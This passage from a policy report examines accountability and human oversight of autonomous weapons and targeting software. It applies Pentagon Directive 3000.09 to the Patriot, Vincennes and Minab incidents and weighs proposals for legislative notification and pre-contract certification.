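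Malik and colleagues propose a further, non-legal level of attribution, designed for cyber weapons but relevant here. A government would have 72 hours after authorising an autonomous system to notify a legislative committee with access to secrets. The committee could then question the people who had reviewed the decision and publish a censored finding. They examined oversight bodies in six countries and think at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. A similar rule for targeting software would not have prevented the strike, but legislators would have known whom to question without waiting for the Pentagon to finish its internal investigation.

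### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot. It also calls for realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

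The directive did not exist in 1988 or 2003, but the earlier cases are a useful test of its wording.

| Case | What a person could decide | What impaired that person's judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado | Whether to fire, within about a minute | Broad missile criteria, poor communications and training to trust the system |
| F/A-18 | Whether to ready the launchers or abort the missile | On Hawley's account, not realising that "ready" meant "fire" |
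| *Vincennes* | Whether to fire, within less than a minute | False reports, and no altitude on the main screens |
| Minab | Not public | Not public |

In the first three cases a person could have prevented the deaths, so the armed forces could have argued that they satisfied the directive's main requirement. Hawley saw this happen with an earlier rule that air-defence systems must remain under "positive human control". Nobody clearly defined the phrase, he writes, and officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automated.

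The more specific requirements would have been much harder to meet. Patriot crews had not practised recognising false alarms, and the *Vincennes* displays were hard to use under pressure. An investigator should therefore examine the requirements for testing, training and controls, which can be traced to identifiable people and records, before debating whether the level of judgment was "appropriate".

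*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the military certify systems before it awards contracts. It argues that the risks are "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in use. The Patriot cases support earlier checks but suggest that this claim is slightly too strong. Commanders changed how batteries operated within days of the first accident, and after the second the Air Force took away their authority to fire without its permission. The first change failed because it added a human decision to a system that was still set to fire by itself.

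The directive is least helpful for Minab. It regulates weapon systems, and it is unclear how far it covers software that proposes targets for planners to approve. A cruise missile that flies accurately to the wrong building has reached the target people set for it. If the press reports are right, the error came earlier, when people relied on old information about what the building was.
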